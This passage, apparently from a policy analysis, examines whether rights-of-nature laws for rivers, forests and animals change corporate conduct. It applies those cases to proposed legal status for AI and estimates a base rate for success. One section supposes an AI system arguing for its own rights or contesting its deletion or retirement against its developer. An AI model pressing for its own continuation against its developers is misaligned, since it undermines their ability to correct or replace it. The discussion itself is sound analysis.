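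When pollution comes from many small sources, a court has no single project to stop. Global Human Rights Direct's *Rivers Have Rights* reports that nitrogen and phosphorus from intensive dairy farming still harm New Zealand's rivers, including the Whanganui. According to the University of Oxford, farmers around Lake Erie argued that even the best practices couldn't guarantee keeping all fertiliser out of the water. If they were right, they had no way to comply with the law, and so little guidance from it about what to change.

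Specific orders are not always obeyed. Officials in Ecuador largely ignored the order to protect the Vilcabamba River and had barely begun to close Yasuní's oil wells by May 2026. Compliance seems to depend on how much must be given up as well as on how clear the order is, because the order on Los Cedros was followed and leaving the forest meant giving up only a possible mine.

The Whanganui shows that an order is not always necessary either, since consultants there changed their practice in order to get permits.

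### When industries fight back

Industries that expect to lose from a legal status often try to repeal, narrow or ban it. An industrial company's appeal weakened the Bangladeshi ruling, farming interests prompted Idaho's ban, and Ecuador's government loosened mining permits in 2026. A report by the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, describes resistance from property developers, mining and fossil fuel companies and consumer goods factories, according to Inside Climate News.

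But the reaction isn't universal. New Zealand let existing users of the Whanganui keep their permits, so they had little reason to fight the Act. Colombia may extend its river rights, ten years after the Atrato ruling. According to International Rivers, a bill before its Congress would automatically recognise the rights of every river and require a national policy within 24 months. A state government, not an industry, brought the appeal that stopped the Ganges ruling.

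*Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions* (Kauffman, 2024) counted 353 proposals for rights of nature up to August 2023. Of the 297 with a decision, 229 (77%) succeeded. The success rate was 62% in the United States and 88% elsewhere. Courts had overturned 12 measures worldwide, 10 of them in the United States, where state law can override local measures. Opponents cannot override a national constitution this way, which helps explain why Ecuador's government turned to a referendum and then to ordinary legislation.

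The rate elsewhere may be high partly because many of the laws have not been tested in court. Ecuador, where people often go to court over nature's rights, accounts for 16 of the 22 failures outside the United States.

### What reviews of many cases found

The economist Viktoria Kahui and two colleagues compared 14 cases from around the world. Their University of Otago summary, *Nature in its own right*, identifies liability as a key design feature and attributes the failure of both the Ganges ruling and the Lake Erie law to unclear liability. Kahui told Hale that communities near a protected river or forest had gained far more power over decisions. But in Mongabay's *How do rights of nature and legal personhood laws differ*, she stressed that there is still little evidence that personhood protects biodiversity.

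Soliev, Pirscher and Schreiber (2025), in *The making of rights of nature*, reviewed 78 articles published between 2012 and 2022, mainly to find out why lawmakers and courts adopt these rights. The more common causes were demands for justice, property disputes, and a few influential people, such as a town councillor in Tamaqua and the judges in India. Environmental damage was not a common cause. The New Zealand forest Te Urewera, for example, was in good condition when it became a legal person in 2014, as part of a settlement with the Tūhoe, a Māori people. One scholar in the review objected that personhood had ruled out returning the land to its former owners.

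Kahui, by contrast, told Hale that each of her 14 cases grew out of a long struggle between outside economic pressure and people living near the resource. The two accounts overlap, since both describe conflicts over who controls land and water. They also suggest that legal status can achieve its supporters' aims without reducing pollution. Reissland Lichman calls the Atrato River a relative success because communities share in its guardianship, although mining there has spread. Legal status for AI could similarly please its supporters without changing what developers do.

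Soliev and colleagues also found that the way new rights fitted into existing law kept supporters from reaching their goals. In Ecuador, for example, judges lacked training and detailed rules. *Rethinking Nature's Rights* (Bustos, 2026) describes similar confusion across the Americas and adds that some rulings have excluded Indigenous peoples from decisions or weakened their land rights. Bustos recommends clearer guidance from legislatures, courts and expert commissions. Arreaga-Vicuña and colleagues suggest building nature's rights into environmental assessments and licences, which is similar to how the Whanganui's status works.

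### Why the famous cases can mislead

People write about cases that are dramatic or important, and those may not be typical. Suppose 200 laws exist and 10 of them change what companies do. If researchers study 8 of the successes and 12 of the failures, their readers will see a success rate of 40%, although the true rate is 5%.

The research is also concentrated in a few countries. Six countries account for 84% of the detailed case studies in the review by Soliev and colleagues, and Ecuador alone accounts for about a third. Ecuador's courts also issued 58 of the 114 rulings that Kauffman counted. Los Cedros is the best evidence that a protective status can work, but the ruling was already prominent before anyone evaluated it, so most rulings have probably achieved less.

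The bias can also work in the opposite direction, making these laws look less effective than they are. Toledo's law became famous because it failed, but a company's decision to avoid a protected river goes unreported.

Hale notes that few cases have ecological data from before the status was granted. Without that data, no one can tell whether a river that is polluted in 2026 is recovering, getting worse or staying the same. There is also little research on how companies respond. Of the 78 articles that Soliev and colleagues reviewed, 61 named people or groups who campaigned for the rights, but only 20 named anyone who opposed the rights or had no influence. Almost all the articles relied on qualitative evidence, which can't be used to estimate how much a company's conduct changed.

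The number of rights-of-nature cases depends on the definition. Verfassungsblog's *Are Rights of Nature Working?* (2024) lists 493 proposals by January 2024, using the same database that gave Kauffman a count of 353 five months earlier. The increase probably reflects a change in what the database included. *The Rights of Nature* (Putzer 2024) lists 495. The approval rate stayed at about three-quarters, but the totals combine constitutions with non-binding declarations.

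### How AI differs from rivers, animals and companies

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely something is. For a law against deleting AI systems, the best available class is rivers and captive animals, because their legal status limits how people can use them. Companies are a better class for a law that lets AI systems own property or run businesses. Neither class is a close match.

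An AI developer makes the system, usually owns it, and is the party that a protective status would restrain. This makes enforcement easier than on the Atrato, because a court would know whom to order and the developer would have money to lose. But the developer could also avoid the status by building systems that don't qualify for it, which a mining company cannot do with a river. SeaWorld did something comparable when it stopped breeding orcas but kept the ones it had. A protective status could therefore change which systems developers build. With a company-like status, a developer could create as many systems with that status as it liked and decide how much money each had, which makes it more likely that the status would shield the developer from liability.

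Developers can copy and alter AI systems cheaply. Copying makes a ban on deletion easier to obey, because storing a model costs far less than abandoning a mine. Developers would therefore be more likely to comply, but the ban would change their conduct less. Alteration makes enforcement harder. If a developer adjusts a model every week, the model's guardian has to show which adjustment injured it.

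A river needs someone else to notice harm and complain, while an AI system might do both itself. That should make enforcement of any rights it had more likely, since the system wouldn't have to wait for volunteers like those who sued in Ecuador. But its developer trains it and can influence what it says, so a judge might give little weight to its complaints, or to its assurances that it is content. A system that argues for its own rights may also frighten legislators into banning such rights.

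The ability to act matters even more for the AI-incentive prediction, which assumes that the rights holder itself responds to the law. Rivers and apes provide no evidence on this, and companies respond only through the people who run them. The record therefore leaves the prediction very uncertain in both directions.

An AI system's guardian may need the developer's help to find out what is happening to the system, because outsiders can't watch a training run as they can watch a forest. Even the guardians of the Mar Menor, an open lagoon, had to ask public agencies repeatedly for information about it. Relying on the developer makes enforcement less likely unless the law gives the guardian a right to inspect the developer's computers and records.

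AI also changes faster than courts decide cases. The Los Cedros case took three years from the first filing to the final ruling, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. An AI system could be retired before its case ended, just as Estrellita the monkey died before hers did, so a legal status attached to one system is less likely to help that system. The delay matters less for a rule covering everything a developer trains, because the rule would still apply to the next model. Temporary court orders can come sooner, but they can help either side. xAI, for example, used one to suspend Minnesota's law.

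### A rough base rate

The base rate here is the share of past proposals for legal status that passed all four stages and changed what companies, owners or keepers do. Each percentage below is the share of cases that passed a stage, out of those that reached it, so multiplying the four in a column gives the base rate. The first column covers every case in the comparison table except Argentina's pending bill. The second leaves out limited liability and corporate constitutional rights. The third uses Kauffman's much larger count for the first two stages.

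| Stage | All 14 decided cases | Without the two corporate cases | All nature-rights proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 12 of 14 (86%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 241 of 297 (81%) |
| Survival of legal challenge | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 229 of 241 (95%) |
| Enforcement or use | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | About 47% |
| Change in conduct | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| **All four stages** | **36%** | **25%** | **About 14%** |

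With so few cases, the rate depends heavily on which ones are counted. Leaving out the two corporate cases, which both passed every stage, lowers it from 36% to 25%. Dropping Wyoming's DAO companies and Europe's electronic persons as well would raise it to 30%. Counting every company in the world as a separate case would bring the first column close to 100%.

The 14% is a better starting point for a protective status because it depends less on famous cases, but it still requires some guesses. The calculation counts the 12 measures that courts overturned as adopted and the other 56 failures as never adopted. It assumes that nobody enforced the 75 American measures or the 26 international documents. For the remaining 128, it uses the enforcement rate among the best-known nature cases that survived, five out of six, which is probably too high for obscure laws. If officials and courts enforced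 only one in ten of all the surviving measures, the overall rate would fall to 3%. The figure for conduct is also on the high side, since it counts earlier consultation on the Whanganui as a success. Without the Whanganui, the 14% falls to 7%. A reasonable range for a protective status is therefore about 3% to 25%.

Proposals for AI legal status will probably be adopted less often than those in the earlier cases. Some American states already forbid AI personhood, and few voters in the June 2026 poll supported it. If a proposal's chance of adoption were 20% instead of 81%, and the other rates stayed the same, its chance of passing all four stages would be about 4%. AI developers are easier to identify than illegal miners and might find compliance cheaper. If that raised the success rate at the last stage from 40% to 70%, the overall chance would rise to about 6%.

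The estimate is higher once a legislature has adopted a status, because the first stage no longer applies. On the same figures, a protective status for AI would then have an 18% chance of changing what developers do, or 31% with the higher rate for the last stage.
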